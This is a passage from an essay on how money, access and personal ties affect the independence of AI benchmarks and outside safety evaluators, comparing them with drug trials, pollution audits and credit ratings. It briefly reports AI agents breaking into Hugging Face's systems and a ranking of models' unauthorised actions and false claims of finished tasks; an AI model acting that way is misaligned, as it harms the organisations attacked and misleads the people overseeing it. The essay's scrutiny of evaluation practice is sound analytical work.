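Competition between the customers limits favouritism. If Arena helped OpenAI, it would risk losing Google as a customer. But big labs have a common interest in rules that reward frequent testing, and the university groups and small companies that lose out under those rules are unlikely to be large customers. Nobody has shown that payment has influenced the leaderboard; if it has, it more plausibly did so by keeping such rules in place than by moving one lab above another.

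Readers can find out about Arena's business more easily than they could about FrontierMath's sponsor, because Arena advertises its services and names some of its customers. But it is harder to work out what the payments mean for a particular score. A commissioned benchmark can name its sponsor and describe the sponsor's rights in one sentence next to the result, whereas a leaderboard would need to show which of the ranked labs are customers, what they buy and how many variants they tried.

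Arena's new ranking of how well models behave covers problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. According to UA.News, several OpenAI models led the preliminary version, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* describes both labs as sources of Arena's money. There is no sign that this funding affected the order, but readers would need to know how much each lab had spent and how many model versions it had tested to check.

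## Whether sponsorship changes results

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than unsponsored studies do. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products and most published trials name their funders. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, in which researchers collect the trials of a class of drugs, divide them by who paid, and compare the outcomes.

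Companies may fund trials of drugs they expect to work, so a gap in results between sponsored and independent trials doesn't prove that the funding affected the outcome. If the gap remains after researchers allow for this, they look for its source. The sponsor may have designed the trial in its own favour, for example by comparing its drug with a weak rival. It may have published only its good results, or described mediocre results in flattering conclusions.

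### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the unsponsored studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

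Reviewers usually check a trial for risks of bias, such as whether patients were assigned to drugs at random and whether patients and doctors knew who got which drug. Sponsored trials did no worse than others on these measures, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware. Cochrane therefore concludes that these checks can't explain the gap. It also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers), so some of the favourable slant came from how the trials were written up.

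Cochrane's comparison mixes different drugs, so some of the gap could still come from companies backing better products. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by Wyeth alone, but in one of the three with other funding.

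The method subtracts one gap from another. In trials sponsored by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on a placebo. In trials without that sponsor, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to the placebo. The sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore:

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points

In 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved. Companies tended to fund better drugs and test them against weaker ones, but the 49% comes from comparing trials that tested the same set of drugs. The effect was 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, whose sponsors often had opposing interests.

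Oostrom found that measured features of the trials, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error runs from −38% to 45%. Unpublished trials explained much more. Only 23% of the relevant trials registered in advance had results in the data. Oostrom estimated that if the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that were available, the effect would fall by between half and nine-tenths, depending on the assumptions.

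The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not registered before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline, but it does let outsiders see which trials never reported results. In an earlier check of this kind, described by the James Lind Library, researchers compared 274 trial protocols with the later publications and found that what was published depended partly on statistical significance. The trial investigators denied suppressing anything.

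More recent trials still show a gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among the most cited industry-sponsored trials of those years, results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of those funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding.

The effect does not appear everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal tests of cholesterol drugs. Results were favourable in 47% of industry-sponsored studies and 72% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. One possible reason the effect was absent is that companies want accurate answers from animal studies before they spend far more on human trials. Besiroglu similarly argued that AI labs need clean tests to steer their own research.

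### When the company being judged pays

An AI lab that hires an evaluator is more like a company that pays an auditor or credit rating agency to judge it than a drug company that pays for research on its products.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. To check the reports, the researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

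Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the likely cost of taking all the measurements. Some auditors probably didn't take them.

The researchers assigned about half of the 473 plants to a new system. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

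Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limits. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme. The plants responded by polluting less. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the new particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

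The experiment can't show how much of this came from separating payment from the client, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. Reported pollution also rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depend on each other. For instance, a flat fee does little good if a plant can still pick a lenient auditor.

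Credit ratings, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, provide a natural experiment. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors. After it switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

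*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a different explanation for the same change. It reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. The higher ratings may therefore have been better informed, since an agency that works for a company may learn more about it. METR's access to internal models is a similar benefit in AI. But better information doesn't easily explain why the increase in ratings would depend on fees.

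### Studies of AI research

Research on industry money in AI has mostly measured how much there is and which papers get attention. Hagendorff and Meding found almost no conflict of interest statements in machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019. They also found that the share of papers with both company and university authors rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share with only academic authors fell by 2.9. Industry papers took up fashionable topics about two years earlier than academic papers on average, and other researchers cited them more.

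*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers a longer period, analysing about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers were increasingly influential, and they mostly cited other industry-funded papers. This suggests that companies have some power over which questions the field treats as important. Neither study tested for a funding effect, meaning whether funded papers reported better results for their funder's products.

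*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of software that looks for broken bones on scans. In four industry-funded studies, the software caught 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in eleven others. It correctly cleared 86% of scans without a fracture, compared with 90% in the others. The margins of error overlap on both measures, so there is no clear funding effect. The pattern could also appear without any difference in quality if the software in the industry-funded studies flagged more scans, since that catches more fractures and raises more false alarms.

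*SemVerBench* (2026) includes a small test of whether AI models do better on questions written by models from the same company, though it doesn't test the effect of funding. The benchmark measures how well models understand the rules that software uses to choose compatible versions of other programs, and models from three companies wrote many of its questions. No company's models had a statistically significant advantage on questions written by their own family. Google's Gemini scored 70.0% on its own questions and 83.9% on those by the other companies' models. With only 60 questions from each family, the test would miss most advantages smaller than about 10 points. The companies also didn't commission the benchmark or know its questions in advance, as a sponsor might.

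### Scores from labs and scores from outsiders

People who design a tool often report better results for it than outsiders do. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' and outsiders' studies of instruments that psychiatrists and courts use to predict violence. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article about one such instrument, reports that the instruments predicted violence about twice as well when their designers ran the study. An AI lab that tests its own model is in a similar position.

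For most AI scores, there is no published result from a second party to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5%. But across all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% differed by that much.

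The 5% threshold ignores ordinary sampling error, and Reuel and colleagues don't say whether the labs' scores were usually the higher ones. Differences in test settings could explain many of the gaps, but labs make this hard to check. On 180 pairs that both a lab and an outsider had reported, outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the labs gave none. The paper discloses that one of its many contributors receives funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

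OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath was 25%, while Epoch AI's was 10%. But the model and the test conditions had changed between the two tests, so the lower outside score doesn't by itself show bias. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of sponsorship, because both tests used a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for.

Labs also choose which scores to show. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, gathered 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10.3% of the possible pairings of configuration and benchmark. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had filled 64.2% of its own smaller table of 14 benchmarks. Many gaps exist only because benchmarks go out of fashion or models have narrow purposes, but a reader can't tell whether a lab skipped a test or ran it and left out the score.

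Trial registries partly address this problem in medicine, where Oostrom used them to estimate how many trials were missing. AI has little comparable to these registries. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for linking to a plan registered before the test, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Competitors' scores can matter as much in a comparison as the lab's own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Only eight reran the competing models under one test setup, and 22 copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. Eight included an evaluation by an outside party. A lab may have to copy scores when it can't run the other model, but copying can also make a competitor look weaker than it is, much as a poor choice of comparison drug does in a trial.

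### What carries over to benchmarks

The medical figures, including the 1.27 ratio, don't carry over directly to benchmarks, because assessing a patient's recovery takes much more judgement than checking a numerical answer. Benchmarks marked by human graders or AI judges are closer to drug trials because they also rely on judgement.

The choice of tasks, settings and publication date does carry over, because none of these choices is mechanical. Eriksson and colleagues cite researchers who argue that today's benchmark tasks, which need a lot of data, suit models from industry, whose share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. This would favour big companies over universities, whoever paid for the benchmark.

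Cochrane's finding about standard checks is also relevant to benchmarks. A sponsored benchmark could have correct answers, clear instructions and careful marking, and still cover the topics on which the sponsor's models do best. Passing a quality review would be little evidence against this bias.

Suppressing results should be harder in AI than in medicine, at least for public tests. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, while running a benchmark may cost a few thousand dollars. If a lab hides a poor score on a public benchmark, others can usually run the test themselves once the model is released. Only the builder and perhaps the sponsor can run a private benchmark, so a poor score is easier to hide. FrontierMath is private and so carries this risk, although Epoch AI can publish results without OpenAI's permission.

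The Gujarat audits are more like paid evaluations of a particular model than like benchmarks. A plant could replace its auditor after a bad report, just as a lab can hire another evaluator. A lab that dislikes its FrontierMath score can't make Epoch AI change it, but it can advertise a different benchmark.

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing benchmarks funded by AI labs with independently funded ones. Branford and Kraft call the FrontierMath and Llama 4 cases clear warning signals, but think that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove. A study of the funding effect wouldn't need to prove intent. Researchers could adapt Oostrom's method by measuring the score gap between two labs' models on a benchmark that one of the labs funded, then subtracting the gap on an independent benchmark in the same subject. They would repeat this for many pairs.

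A study of whether sponsorship changes benchmark results would need more sponsored benchmarks than the few that are publicly known, and independent benchmarks similar enough to compare with them. Researchers would also need to know who funded each one. Medical researchers can usually sort trials by funder because the publications name them. Researchers sorting AI benchmarks this way in November 2024 would have wrongly classed FrontierMath as independent, because OpenAI's funding was not yet public.

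## Who takes money from AI labs, and what independence means

Even a complete list of who paid for what would not show which testers are independent. METR takes no money from AI companies, but when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, but Epoch AI published the result without a non-disclosure agreement. A reader who looked only at the money would trust METR's result more, although OpenAI had more control over METR's write-up than xAI had over Epoch AI's.

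"Independent" can mean at least five things, and an organisation may have some of them without the others.

- Money: whether it takes cash or free services from the labs it judges.
- Publication: whether a lab can approve, cut or block what it publishes.
- Ownership: who owns the tests it writes and the results.
- Access: what a lab lets it see, and whether the lab can stop.
- Personal ties: whether its staff have worked for a lab, hold shares in one or are close to people there.

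### Four policies on money

METR is the strictest about taking money from labs. It is funded by donations from foundations such as Pew and Packard, from individuals and from pooled funds. The UK's AI Security Institute also donates, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising. Under its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), staff sort information about funding, relationships with labs and technical material into six levels of secrecy. Donors may have good reasons to want privacy, but outsiders have to rely on METR to disclose the ties that matter.

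Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out nearly the opposite policy. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses side grants and fees that depend on the result, and it takes any employee with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its findings.

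FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, charges labs but limits how much it earns from them. Under the consulting policy in FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, for-profit AI developers pay market rates where practical, and their money may not exceed 10% of FAR.AI's total annual revenue. If L is its income from these companies and D is everything else, the rule is:

L ≤ 0.1 × (L + D), so L ≤ D / 9

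FAR.AI would therefore lose at most a tenth of its income if all its AI company clients left at once, which most organisations could survive. It also promises to disclose the fraction of its income that comes from AI companies. Readers cannot work out the same fraction for Epoch AI from its list of funders.

FAR.AI gives up more on ownership and publication. The client may own the work, and non-disclosure agreements often stop FAR.AI from commenting on matters such as its tests of unreleased models, when a public warning could still affect the release. But FAR.AI will not sign anything that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example if it reveals an unfixed security hole, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

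Epoch AI considers whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs" before it accepts a project. It prefers work it can release, with exceptions such as sensitive consulting for governments. Editorial independence does not always include the freedom to disclose funding. With FrontierMath, Epoch AI could publish any company's score but could not name its sponsor in the first paper.

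Epoch AI also lists a 2025 collaboration with METR to build a software engineering benchmark. So an evaluator that refuses lab money can still use the work of a benchmark builder that accepts it. The tie is remote and probably harmless, but a reader would not learn of it from METR's own funding policy.

### Should evaluators charge the labs?

Apollo justifies charging by arguing that evaluation should become more like larger, established industries, where professionals expect fair pay. FAR.AI and Epoch AI charge because they do not want to subsidise private companies. If a charity tests a lab's product for free, its donors pay for work the lab could easily afford.

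Donations are also an unreliable source of income. METR once said that fundraising limited its recruiting, and that recruiting was the main limit on its research. Its staff have to understand how a lab trains its models to judge the lab's safety arguments, so METR competes for people who could work at the labs, where pay has been rising fast. Donors can also stop giving, and Epoch AI would lose far more if Coefficient Giving, its main funder, left than METR or FAR.AI would if any single lab did. A donor of that size has as much power over an organisation as a large client, although the organisation usually isn't evaluating the donor.

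The main argument against charging labs is that evaluators, like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, need repeat business. Apollo's ban on side grants stops a lab from rewarding it with a gift, but a second contract could be worth more.

FAR.AI's cap is a good solution for a single organisation, and Apollo's published norms include nothing like it. But if every evaluator adopted the cap, labs could pay for at most a tenth of the field's work, and donors or governments would have to fund the rest. That may be the right outcome, but it seems unlikely at the scale that labs, regulators and evaluators now discuss. People have therefore started to consider other ways to collect the labs' money, such as pooled funds.

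### Free access as support

Refusing cash does not end dependence on labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and free tokens. AVERI, an institute that studies and carries out AI audits, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts model credits from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for one of AVERI's audits, Miles Brundage of AVERI answered that the institute "didn't take any compensation for this work". That answers the question about the audit, but Google DeepMind is one of the six companies that give AVERI credits.

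These gifts could be worth a lot. OpenAI's own researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. At that rate, each member of an evaluator's staff would use $150,000 worth over 250 working days, and a team of twenty would use $3 million. METR's staff may use much less, but a cash gift of $3 million would be the fifth largest on Epoch AI's list.

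If a lab withdrew free use of a released model, the evaluator could raise money and buy the same tokens as any other customer. But an evaluator that loses access to unreleased models, training records or a model's unedited reasoning can't buy it back, because nobody sells it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a METR disclosure that working with nonpublic models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

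An evaluator can also lose access without a dispute. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, but afterwards it seemed to have no special access for a while, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Nothing suggests that the labs were punishing METR, but they had no obligation to continue giving it access.

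Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what information it gets and how much time it has. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying any of these. Time is the easiest to overlook. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four, NPR reported. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit the schedule. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Since labs usually prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, a short deadline can help a lab even if the lab wasn't trying to influence the result.

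Researchers sometimes use AI when they are short of time. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, and had six days in total on OpenAI's premises. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they admitted was "significantly worse" than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Their conclusions may be right, but the limited time affected the quality of their work, just as a limited budget would have.

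Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only choose which terms to accept. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. His claim may be slightly too strong, since labs also need evaluators whom the public trusts, and Anthropic made concessions in its talks with METR.

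### Anthropic's three tiers

In mid-October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Evaluators need to know how a model was trained to judge whether it is safe, but a lab may regard those details as valuable intellectual property, which leads to disputes and redactions.

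On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that METR had access similar to an employee's, and that the company was developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

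| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as METR does not reveal the redacted information.

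The tiers weaken the argument that a lab needs a veto to protect its secrets. METR sees more of Anthropic's secrets than any other outside evaluator and needs no approval, whereas SecureBio, in the first tier, sees less and does need it. The rule covers every evaluator in that tier, whatever its subject, so the danger of publishing details of biological weapons probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, Anthropic gives more freedom to evaluators it knows well, or to those that could easily stop working with it.

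The tiers also give evaluators a non-financial reason to please AI labs. For example, SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. There is no public evidence that this has influenced SecureBio's review.

METR soon had to rely on its rights when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. METR could still publish its conclusion and tell readers about the redactions, so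 Anthropic did not suppress an uncomfortable finding, but readers have to take much of it on trust. The report prompted concern in the field, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

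Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers their computing costs and lends them devices and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR's policy is not to accept a fee. Apollo normally asks for market rates, so OpenAI probably pays it, although Apollo's norms allow exceptions. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description whatever the fee.

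Transluce's terms with OpenAI show how much control a lab can have over an assessor it does not pay. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides on any request for more access during the six-week pilot. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, which outsiders have no other way of checking. Transluce has some protection, because it can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

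Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for a better second engagement.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

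The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip, but it also means that an assessor may learn about a problem and be unable to describe it. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list gets in touch, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

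Mother Jones, which disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Any company would want to vet outsiders before giving them access to unreleased models, and Transluce's agreement mentions security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as grounds for screening. Control over who talks to the assessors is harder to defend, because the people with the most worrying things to say may be left out.

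OpenAI can also limit an assessment by defining its scope. METR may set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's willingness to complain during the pilot is a good sign for its independence, but the complaint suggests that Apollo may not be able to answer the questions it set out to study in its final reports.

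Some former OpenAI employees saw the terms as a retreat. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. All three may have a grievance against the company, but Transluce, which has none, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

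According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the employees over improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### Staff who know each other

METR disclosed in one report that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that also housed some lab staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Few evaluators could claim to have no such ties. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

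Apollo takes staff with a financial interest off an evaluation, and this rule is easy to apply because someone either owns shares or doesn't. Friendship is harder to define, and an organisation of thirty people that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might have nobody left to assess Anthropic. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help with people who move directly between an assessor and the lab. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, suggested that academics, government agencies and civil society groups could also act as evaluators. That would widen the pool, though many academics who know the field well have lab ties too.

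Larger firms may also have other business with the labs they evaluate. Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator, while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. Accenture has a commercial interest in people thinking well of Anthropic's products, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention this. Readers should know about the connection even if the evaluators never meet the colleagues who sell Claude, especially since Accenture could lose that business if its evaluators embarrassed Anthropic.

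### Donors and investors

Bak-Coleman based his comparison with BP and Shell on a map of the people and money around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants labs to use "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. One example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member organisation, and previously worked at OpenAI, Longview Philanthropy and a university centre with funding from the effective altruism movement. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman relied heavily on AI to draw the map and asked readers to report errors, so any single link may be wrong, but he documents the general pattern well.

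He expected people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their lab shares into charitable vehicles. The donor then no longer profits if the lab does well, which is an improvement. But the charity does, and if it funds evaluators, it has more money to give them.

This matters more to an evaluator when the charity has more of its wealth in the lab. Suppose a charity gives an evaluator $8 million a year and keeps 5% of its assets in one lab. If a damning report cut the lab's value by 10%, the charity would lose 0.5% of its assets, and a proportional cut in the grant would cost the evaluator $40,000. If the charity kept half of its assets in the lab, the evaluator would lose $400,000. Neither loss would be likely to sway a report. The much larger risk is that the donor dislikes the report and stops the grant, which would cost the evaluator the whole $8 million.

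The donor's opinions therefore matter more than the share price, and those opinions do not all favour the labs. Many people who fund AI safety work do so because they think AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator that wants to please them may have more reason to find danger than to overlook it. METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration was not a favour to Anthropic. This doesn't make the evaluators neutral, but it weakens the comparison with an oil company's charity, which would hardly want to hear that oil was more dangerous than people thought.

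Bak-Coleman also expected to hear that former lab employees on evaluators' staff have sold their shares. Selling removes the financial interest, and an evaluator can check the sale. But former employees may still have friends at the lab, think as they did there, or hope to return.

In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest after the newspaper Byline Times reported that a UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). The reported ties were to the labs' funders, so a rule against taking money from labs would not have covered them.

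Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has invested in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders care about more than money. But Goodfire could still have reasons to favour OpenAI, as a client and possible buyer, and to be useful to Anthropic, as a shareholder. These pressures might partly cancel out, but readers of Goodfire's published findings about OpenAI could judge that only if both relationships were disclosed alongside them.

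## What to disclose, to whom and when

Goodfire could explain its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic in two sentences next to its findings. A commissioned benchmark needs a longer disclosure because the sponsor may own the questions, read the answers and restrict what the builder can reveal. OpenAI could do all three with FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's first public acknowledgement mentioned only OpenAI's "support".

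### What a full disclosure contains

Many disclosures give only the sponsor's name. In its preliminary report, the UN's scientific panel on AI listed the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel gave no amounts, did not separate money from in-kind support, and published neither the donors' conditions nor its members' own interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. But without the amounts, readers can't tell whether a donor paid for a meeting or for half the budget.

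The amount matters because it shows how much the recipient has to lose. Estimates based on Epoch AI's job advertisements put the cost of FrontierMath's 300 problems between about $200,000 and $1.1 million, which is about 5% to 27% of the $4.1 million that Epoch AI's main funder gave it in 2024. A sponsor may have a fair reason to keep the exact price secret, since other builders would ask for the same amount. The builder could then publish a range, or the sponsor's share of its yearly income. The total should include free computing and model use, valued at the price other customers pay.

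Benchmark developers should also disclose what share of the problems the sponsor owns and what share it can see. Epoch AI calls the part of FrontierMath that OpenAI can see "a subset", which could mean a tenth of the problems or nearly all of them. If the sponsor has promised not to misuse the test, readers need to know whether the promise is in writing and whether it covers uses other than training.

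Rights over publication include the right to approve a report, cut parts of it, delay it or withdraw from it. Readers also need to know whether the company used these rights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) handles this well. Its opening summary says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

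Staff ties include past jobs and consulting, shares they hold, and jobs they are discussing. The builder should also state what it is keeping confidential, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the disclosure is complete. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. That is a problem with technical evidence, but a builder can easily state that it has left out the price.

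### Journal rules and reporting templates

Medical journals have the most established rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has authors fill in a standard form covering all support for the work itself, with no time limit, and other relevant ties over the past three years, including gifts of equipment or writing help. Authors also describe the sponsor's role in the study and any restrictions on publishing it. An author following these rules for a benchmark would disclose the payment and probably the confidentiality clause. They might still leave out that the sponsor could read the answers, because a drug trial has no answer key.

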